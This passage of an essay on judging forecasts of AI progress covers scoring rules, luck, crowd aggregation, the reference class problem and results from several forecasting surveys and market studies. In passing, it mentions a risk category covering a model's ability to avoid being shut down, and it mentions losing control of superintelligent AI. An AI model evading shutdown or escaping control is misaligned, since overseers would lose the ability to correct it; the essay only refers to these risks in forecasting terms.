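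Singling out the event in advance is essential. In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) imagine a state lottery won by the wife of its president, who held three of more than ten million tickets. The president protests that someone had to win and that a stranger's win would have been just as improbable. He is right about the probabilities, but nobody had a reason to single out any particular stranger. Gurevich and Passmore would also count an event that nobody named beforehand if its description is so simple that someone could naturally have written it in advance, as with "the president's wife wins."

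They also warn that if people specify enough improbable events, at least one will probably happen. A forecaster who correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events has a 95% chance of seeing at least one occur. A critic could search the forecaster's record for that event and present it alone, but it wouldn't refute the forecasts. This objection doesn't apply to the Olympiad forecasts, because Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the event more than three years before it happened.

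### Judging only after something striking

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the public checks forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time, and even the most skilful forecasters will look bad. People often look for good forecasters this way, by waiting for a dramatic event and asking who predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press gave great attention to the economists who had seen it coming.

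"Forecaster's Dilemma" used 10,000 simulated, partly predictable outcomes to show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance and made the best possible forecast each time. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts, a huge exaggeration when most outcomes lie between −2 and 2. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. The extremist also scored better on those outcomes when both gave full probability distributions.

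The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, but AI milestones rarely are. Suppose an enthusiast gives each of five milestones a 90% chance of arriving by some date, a more cautious forecaster gives each one 20%, and one of the five arrives. The enthusiast gave that outcome 4.5 times the probability the cautious forecaster did. For each of the other four, the cautious forecaster gave the actual outcome eight times the probability the enthusiast did, so a single failure more than cancels the enthusiast's lead from the success. Journalists writing about the milestone that arrived will probably quote the enthusiast and leave out the four that didn't.

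Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. A reader who wants to know how reliable the enthusiast's 90% forecasts are should look at every milestone that received that probability, including those that got no news coverage.

### Luck among many forecasters

If enough people guess, some will be right by chance. Suppose 1,000 people each pick a year at random between 2026 and 2045 for the arrival of some AI milestone. If it arrives in that period, about 50 of them will have named the right year. If all 1,000 do the same for a second, unrelated milestone that also arrives in that period, about two or three will probably get both right and appear to be skilled forecasters.

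Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 have real insight and name the right year half the time, while the other 990 guess and have a 5% chance of being right. About five of the ten and 50 of the 990 will be right about the first milestone, so someone who named the right year has only about a 9% chance of being one of the ten. Being right is substantial evidence of insight, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but the odds beforehand were 1 to 99. We easily forget those odds and start from 50%, because we usually hear of such forecasters only after they have been right.

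In the comments under Christiano's post, one reader gave AI a 30% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad. When asked why, the reader said it was "just an intuition" that the task would prove easier than most people thought. Judged by the medal alone, this reader's forecast was the best of the three, with a probability nearly twice Yudkowsky's and nearly four times Christiano's. But we can't tell from the medal whether the intuition reflected insight or luck.

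A bad forecast can be just as hard to interpret. Alexander Wei led the small team behind OpenAI's gold medal. Mowshowitz reports that in 2021 Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of much easier competition problems, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

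## Scoring many forecasts together

Luck matters less as the number of questions grows, because few people keep guessing right by chance. To compare forecasters over many questions, we need a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number that we can average. Some rules reward people for stating probabilities they don't believe, and even two rules that avoid this problem can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

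### The Brier score and the log score

Suppose someone has given probabilities to N yes/no events. Let p be the probability they gave to one of the events, and let o be 1 if that event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared gap between p and o, averaged over all the events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

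The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't:

Log score = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

The best possible log score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores −0.69. The difference between two forecasters' log scores on a question is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If the questions are independent, we can add these differences, and a total lead of 3 means the leader gave the whole set of outcomes about 20 times the probability the rival did.

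Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose you believe that an event has probability q, but you state p. With probability q the event happens and you score (1 − p)². Otherwise you score p². Your expected Brier score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what you state, and (p − q)² is zero if you state your real belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. The expected log score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

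Scoring forecasters by the unsquared gap between p and o fails this test. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 1, so they would do best by stating 100%.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only in forecasters who want a good expected score. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, because extreme forecasts are more likely to finish either first or last.

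### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A Brier score mixes a forecaster's calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let w be a group's share of all the forecasts, p the probability stated in that group, f the share of its events that happened, and F the share that happened in the whole set. Then

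Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − F)² + F(1 − F)

The sum Σ w(p − f)² is the calibration error, which is zero if the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The sum Σ w(f − F)² measures discrimination, or how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it lowers the score. The remaining term, F(1 − F), is the uncertainty of the events, which no forecaster can change.

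In the earlier example of two calibrated forecasters and twenty AI milestones, one forecaster said 50% every time and the other said 80% for half the milestones and 20% for the rest. A third, overconfident forecaster sorted the milestones into the same halves but said 95% and 5%.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
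| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better than the one who always says 50%, despite being less well calibrated. The overconfident forecaster could also improve their score to 0.16 just by giving less extreme probabilities, whereas the other would have to learn something about the milestones to improve.

The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If only one event in twenty happens, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475. That looks much better than 0.16, but getting it takes no ability to tell one event from another. A fairer measure, called skill, divides the forecaster's score by a baseline's score on the same questions and subtracts the result from 1. The forecaster with 0.16 has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%, against a baseline of always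 saying 50%, while the forecaster with 0.0475 has a skill of zero against a baseline of always saying 5%.

### When the two scores disagree

*Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (Madeka, 2017) gives an example in which the Brier score favours a forecaster whom most people would consider worse. An event has a 10% chance of happening each day. Forecaster A always says 0% and forecaster B always says 25%. Over many days, A can expect a Brier score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.1125, so A does better, since lower is better. But the first time the event happens, A's log score becomes minus infinity and stays there, however accurate A's later forecasts are. B's log score will be about −0.40.

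A forecaster who said 10% every day would expect to beat both of them under either rule. The rules differ only in which mistake they penalize more. The Brier score favors A, because 0% is 10 points from the true 10% and 25% is 15 points away. The log score penalizes calling a possible event impossible more than any other mistake.

The difference matters for AI milestones that forecasters thought very unlikely. If one person gave an event 1% and another gave it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, a gap that reflects the likelihood ratio of ten. The log score is better for someone who has to prepare for rare events and needs to know whether a forecaster's 1% differs from their 0.1%. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one forecast, which is useful if a single careless 0% would otherwise outweigh hundreds of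 good forecasts.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Scoring a forecast of a quantity only on the probability it gave to passing some threshold wastes information. Madeka points out that before the 2016 US election, the Princeton Election Consortium was surer than FiveThirtyEight that Hillary Clinton would win, but FiveThirtyEight gave more probability to a Clinton landslide. If she had won by a landslide, a score based only on who won would have favoured Princeton, even though FiveThirtyEight had forecast the margin better.

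The solution is to score every possible threshold. Let F(x) now be the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and let y be the actual result. The score is

∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or lower?", and the integral adds these up. The rule is proper because the Brier score is proper at every threshold. Its usual name is the continuous ranked probability score, and Bosse (2024) discusses it among the scores for epidemic forecasts.

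If a forecaster is certain of one value, this score is the distance between that value and the result. The best score on OSWorld, the benchmark of computer tasks, was 72.6% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who had been certain of 60% would score 12.6 points (lower is better). One who had spread their probability evenly between 45% and 75% would score about 7.8. If the result had been exactly 60%, the certain forecaster would have scored 0 and the cautious one 2.5, so caution would have made the score only modestly worse.

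The same formula works for dates, with the score in years. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, a forecaster certain of September 2035 would score nine years, and one who had spread their probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046 would score about six. Until an event happens, one can score only the part of the distribution that covers past years.

The log score can also be used for distributions. It is then the logarithm of the probability density at the actual result, but it doesn't reward probability placed near that result. Madeka shows the same weakness in a score that applies the Brier formula separately to each possible number of electoral votes. If the result is 227 votes, a forecaster who was certain of 226 scores as badly as one who was certain of 538. Scoring every threshold would give them penalties of 1 and 311.

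Surveys often ask people for only a few points of a distribution, such as an interval that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. A proper score for such an interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. On OSWorld, an interval from 50% to 70% would miss the result by 2.6 points and score 20 + 10 × 2.6 = 46. An interval from 40% to 80% would contain the result and score 40, which is better, but it would have scored worse than the narrower interval if the result had been 65%.

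### Three yes/no questions from the AI Digest

The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 shows how little a handful of yes/no questions can establish. At the time, OpenAI rated several risks from its models as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to avoid being shut down. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings rose. The Brier score of the median forecasts is

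(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3 = 0.2575

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecasts. The log score is also slightly better for the 50% forecasts, at −0.693 against −0.715. But the median forecasts together gave the three rises a probability of 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or 11.7%, and the 50% forecasts gave them 12.5%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, so we have learned almost nothing about which forecasts to trust.

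The median forecast on the unanswerable question about persuasion was 40%, and an answer would have determined whether the forecasts scored better than always saying 50%. The average score over four questions would have been 0.233 if the rating had stayed the same, which is better than always saying 50%, and 0.283 if it had risen, which is clearly worse.

Splitting the score doesn't help with so few questions. Since all three events happened, the uncertainty and discrimination terms are both zero, and the entire 0.2575 is counted as calibration error. But even if the median forecasts had been exactly right and the questions independent, all three ratings would have risen about 12% of the time.

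The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the score. OpenAI's rating for weapons would become high if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that models would not come up with new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but overlooked or underrated the help that models could give novices, which was enough for a high rating. Forecasters could correct this error before the next survey.

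### Seven quantities

The same survey asked for forecasts of seven quantities: the best scores on five benchmarks, the combined revenue of three AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), and the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Another, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning problems, and a score of 1 corresponds to a baseline set by human experts.

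| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If the questions were independent and each outcome was equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be above it about 23% of the time (in 29 of 128 combinations), so this is weak evidence that the group underestimated AI. Without public concern, which isn't a measure of AI progress, the count is five out of six, and five or more would be above the median about 11% of the time. But two of the five, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were so close to the forecast that a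 slightly different test could have put them below it.

Counting outcomes above and below the forecasts also ignores the size of the errors, which is hard to compare across units. Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, which Epoch AI considers the most striking result of the survey. By the same measure, the forecast of public concern was worse, at 3.2 times the outcome. But it was off by less than 1.4 percentage points, because almost nobody named technology as the main problem before or after. Anyone who combines such errors into one score has to decide how many billions of dollars of revenue should count as much as one point on a benchmark.

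Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, whose $4.7 billion total relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly right partly because it combined forecasts from people who had seen a new top score with forecasts from people who hadn't. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the final value, and that the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high.

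The survey participants were not typical of AI researchers or the public. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even this group underestimated revenue by half. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made the same mistake on revenue but expected somewhat higher benchmark scores than AI achieved.

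People with different views of the longer-term future scored about equally well on these questions. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but a difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Some people expect fast progress on benchmarks but still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

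Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected under good calibration. The figure for single questions ranged from 87% for SWE-bench Verified down to 58% for revenue. But the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, so many of them depend on the same event. If revenue had been $20 billion, many of the revenue intervals that missed would have been right. The 77% figure shows that the group as a whole had about the right amount of uncertainty for one year's events, but most individuals could still have been overconfident or too cautious.

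### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT has more questions and a longer wait before scoring. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made the final changes to their forecasts by 31 October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those.

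Superforecasters and experts in the tournament were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute measured accuracy in standard deviations of the participants' scores. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

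The overall result obscures errors in opposite directions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, and both overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general tendency to expect too little change from technology would not explain their errors. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

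### Baselines and crowds

The educated public is easy to outperform. The institute also compared the individual participants of the XPT with two simple rules that were harder to beat. "No change" repeats the current value, and "the trend continues" extends the recent rate of change. On average, neither superforecasters nor experts beat either rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

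Forecasters in other fields have had the same trouble. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2022) tested several teams' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. No team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, though some did at three or four weeks. The latest figures already contain most of the information useful for a short-term forecast, and knowledge of how an epidemic spreads matters more over longer periods.

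How hard a baseline is to beat depends on the questions. In the AI Digest's survey, a baseline of "no change" was easy to beat. The median forecast was closer to the outcome than the starting value was for six of the seven quantities, and the exception was public concern, which hardly moved. AI was improving quickly on the benchmarks chosen for the survey, so anyone who expected substantial progress would have beaten the baseline.

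For AI, "the trend continues" is a harder baseline to beat, but it is also vaguer. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes two ways he misjudged the trend in his own forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points, when low scores tend to multiply. A doubling from 2% to 4% can be followed by a doubling from 10% to 20%. Extending the trend from 2% by adding points or by multiplying can give very different answers, so a fair test has to specify the period and the type of curve before the outcome is known.

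Combined forecasts did better than individual ones. Taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but none that they beat a forecast that extended the trend. Among the COVID-19 forecasts, a simple average of all the teams was also one of the best performers.

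Some of this gain is a matter of arithmetic. If several people forecast the same event, then

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast an event at 10%, 40% and 70%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. The average forecast is 40%, with a squared error of 0.36, and the difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast's squared error can therefore never exceed the group's average squared error, even if nobody in the group knows anything about the subject. Medians don't have this guarantee, but they usually behave similarly.

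Because averaging improves a crowd's score, it is unfair to compare a crowd with an individual. A lone forecaster who scores slightly worse than the median forecast of fifty experts may still be better than most of the fifty. Averaging also doesn't protect a crowd whose members all err in the same direction. If the three people had said 10%, 11% and 12%, averaging would have improved their score by almost nothing.

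### What experts expected by late 2026

LEAP surveys many more experts about AI than the XPT did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. For most quantities, the experts give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so their answers can be scored with a proper scoring rule once the questions resolve. Several outcomes have already exceeded the forecasts.

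| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% by early 2026 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panelists) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
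| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts surveyed in November and December 2025 forecast a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment below the institute's article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth nearly seven points. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but ability improved less than the rise in the score suggests.

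The rest of the outcomes in the table come from Todd, who was a member of the panel. On FrontierMath, AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then, so the result was higher than most of the experts expected, but not all. The median forecast from the public was 50%.

The benchmark had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors were in the answer key, a system that solved every problem correctly would have lost marks on the old version. The score the experts were forecasting may therefore have had a lower ceiling than the score AI later reached. That could explain some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain four years of it.

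All five forecasts in the table were too low, but early results favour those who expected fast progress. An AI system can beat a forecast for December 2026 in April, but nobody can confirm until December that progress fell short of it. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

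Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The project AI Impacts had earlier surveyed a much broader group, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports on its October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the next survey, in December 2024. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054.

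OpenAI's proof came 21 months after that survey. The median alone is not enough to score the researchers' forecast, but we can make a rough estimate if we assume that a researcher thought the event equally likely to happen in any year, given that it hadn't happened yet. A median 30 years away then implies a chance of about 2.3% per year, and about 4% by September 2026. A median ten years away implies about 11% by the same date. The proof would favour the ten-year forecast by a factor of nearly three, which is substantial for one question but far smaller than the gap between 2034 and 2054 might suggest.

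*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of its numerical predictions were too fast. Todd points out that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue is the one quantity that the AI Digest's participants, the superforecasters in LEAP and *AI 2027* all underestimated.

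Forecasts can contain such errors and still be well calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. A few thousand forecasts that are consistently too low would barely change an average over a million questions.

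## Choosing which events to count together

Whether those crowds are well calibrated about AI depends on which of the million questions one counts. The full set, the questions about technology, and the questions about AI could each give a different answer. A frequency is always measured over some group of events, called a reference class. Forecasters choose a reference class when they look up how often similar things have happened, and people who judge forecasters choose one when they decide which past forecasts count as a track record.

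### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the 19th century, in *The Logic of Chance*. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine English people in ten but helps nine people in ten who have tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true at once. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. He has a 90% chance of harm if he is counted among English people, but a 90% chance of benefit if he is counted among people with tuberculosis. Nothing in the two statistics shows which group to use when deciding whether he should go.

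Hans Reichenbach, who defended the frequency view of probability in the 20th century, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis. But he recognised that there may be good statistics on each of two classes and hardly any on people who belong to both. If we keep narrowing the class to fit Smith better, it eventually contains only Smith, and the frequency within it can only be 0 or 1.

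Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that people who treat probability as a degree of belief also face the reference class problem. If they require beliefs to fit the known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Accounts that require only consistency need no reference class, but they give no reason to act on the resulting number. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories of probability. The philosopher Devanesan similarly argues that doctors who treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief must still decide which facts about the patient should shape that belief.

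It is hard to choose which events to count together by using all the relevant evidence because, as Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear what counts as relevant without appealing to probabilities. For example, Smith's nationality is relevant only if it changes his chances, which are what we were trying to find out.

### Three base rates for one milestone

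At the start of 2026, the best AI score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40.7%, so AI failed 59.3% of the problems. Suppose a forecaster wanted the probability that AI would halve that failure rate within the year, which would take a score of about 70%. The AI Digest's survey includes four benchmarks with a maximum score of 100%, and their 2025 results provide some past cases.

| Benchmark | Failure rate at the start | Failure rate at the end of 2025 | Halved? |
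|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 28.3% | 19.1% | No |
| Cybench | 65% | 18% | Yes |
| OSWorld | 75.5% | 27.4% | Yes |
| FrontierMath | 76% | 59.3% | No |

The base rate is 50% if the class includes all four benchmarks. It is 67% if the class includes only benchmarks on which AI started the year below 50%, as it did on FrontierMath in 2026, because this excludes SWE-bench Verified. If the class includes only mathematics benchmarks, FrontierMath is the only one left, and the base rate is 0%.

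All three choices are reasonable. The first class has the most cases, the second has the most similar starting scores and the third has the same subject. Reichenbach's rule is little help because none of the classes is large enough for reliable statistics. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for handling small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class, which changes the base rates to 50%, 60% and 33%. This is more sensible than giving an event a probability of zero because it failed to happen once, but the highest estimate is still nearly twice the lowest.

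The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, on a corrected version of the benchmark. This result favours the 60% estimate over the 33% estimate by a factor of 1.8, so it is weak evidence about which class was better. Anyone choosing a class now, knowing the result, could easily find one that makes the success look likely.

Forecasters could settle some of these disputes if they had many more cases. If two reference classes gave different probabilities for thousands of milestones, forecasters could take the milestones on which the classes disagreed most and check which probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that statistical tools still can't solve it for an individual case. AI forecasters have only a few benchmarks a year, far fewer cases than the thousands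 of drivers insurers can compare.

### Which forecasts belong in a track record

The choice of which questions to count together can change who looks like the better forecaster. Over the 38 resolved questions of the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. But on four AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the Olympiad gold medal, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

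The two results are compatible because the superforecasters did better on some other subjects. For example, their median forecasts of hydrogen prices and carbon capture were closer to the outcomes than the experts'. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The experts may therefore have led on AI because they knew more about it. Alternatively, specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own technology, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. Four questions can't show which explanation is right. Greater knowledge would be a reason to trust the experts on the next AI milestone, but if they were right only because they expected a lot from AI, their forecasts could be too high if progress slows.

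The gap between 24.6% and 9.7% is also an imperfect measure of skill, because an average of the probabilities given to what happened isn't a proper score. Forecasters can expect to raise that average by exaggerating their confidence. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress besides these four, so "the AI questions" could mean more than one class.

The right class also depends on the forecast being judged. The four AI questions are similar to a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. They are much less similar to a forecast of how many office jobs AI will replace, because that also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI.

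### Does skill carry over between fields?

If forecasters were equally good at every subject, a judge could count all their forecasts together. The XPT suggests that some skill carries over between subjects. Superforecasters had mostly proved themselves on geopolitical questions, yet they were far more accurate than the educated public on a mixture of other subjects. But this skill did not make up for the experts' advantage on the four AI questions.

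The study of a million resolved questions, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, compares fields on a much larger scale. It covers ten years of forecasts in 12 fields from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting website Metaculus. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the crowds were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Their forecasts later became more accurate, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

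NEWSru.co.il reports that the crowds systematically overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when fields are counted together. For example, if forecasters give a 70% chance to each of 100 events in one field and 100 in another, and 80 happen in the first and 60 in the second, the combined forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

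The error on technology shows how much the choice of class matters for AI. A reader who counts an AI milestone as a technology event would lower the crowd's probability to correct for past overestimates. If they grouped it with the XPT's AI questions instead, they would raise the probability, because AI progress was faster than the XPT's forecasters expected. Both records can be accurate, since they come from different people and different kinds of question. The reader still has to decide which record resembles the new forecast.

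The published study is more careful than its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, which suggested that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, warns that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that good calibration means little without discrimination.

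*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured both qualities using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Events with the same price happened at different rates in different fields. Among Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents, which most people would read as a 75% chance, Le estimates that the event happened 88.6% of the time in politics and 69.1% in weather. Prices in politics were too close to 50%, and Polymarket showed the same pattern.

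Politics was by far the worst calibrated of the six fields on Kalshi, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in sport. Yet it had the best Brier score, at 0.119 against 0.185 in sport. The events in the two fields were almost equally uncertain, but political prices were far better at separating those that happened from those that didn't. Part of the reason may be that sports results are made hard to predict. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. A modest score in sport may therefore be a better performance than a good score in an easier field.

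Even a single category such as politics can combine contracts with opposite pricing errors. In trades made one to three hours before a contract closed, political prices as a whole looked slightly too extreme. But Le found that Electoral College contracts were priced much too close to 50%, while some smaller groups of political contracts were priced too extremely. Correcting all political prices toward 50% would have moved the Electoral College prices in the wrong direction.

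Le also tried predicting calibration from the field, the time remaining and the size of the trade. The predictions worked fairly well for new combinations within the six fields, explaining about 72% of the variation, but did poorly when Le withheld an entire field. How well a market forecasts elections may therefore be a poor guide to how well it forecasts AI. The study has no category for AI. On Polymarket, technology launches are in a leftover group with celebrity events and meme markets. This group makes up 42.5% of the platform's markets, and Le leaves it out of the comparison between fields.

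Other evidence suggests that crowds forecast some fields much better than others. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, note that prediction markets often match or beat experts and polls on elections and finance. But the markets did worse than simple rules on infectious diseases, where most traders lack specialist knowledge.

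None of these market studies follows the same people from one field to another. Different people may trade on elections and on AI, so a difference between fields could reflect who took part rather than how far anyone's skill carries over. Judging a particular person would require their forecasts in both fields.

### When no past cases seem to fit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that neither the forecaster nor the judge can find a suitable class of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. They compare forecasts by how closely the past cases resemble the event. An insurer's estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough to set a price. Political events are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who said that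 Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction by AI much further along the same scale. People have proposed counting it with events such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these gives any information about the two main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

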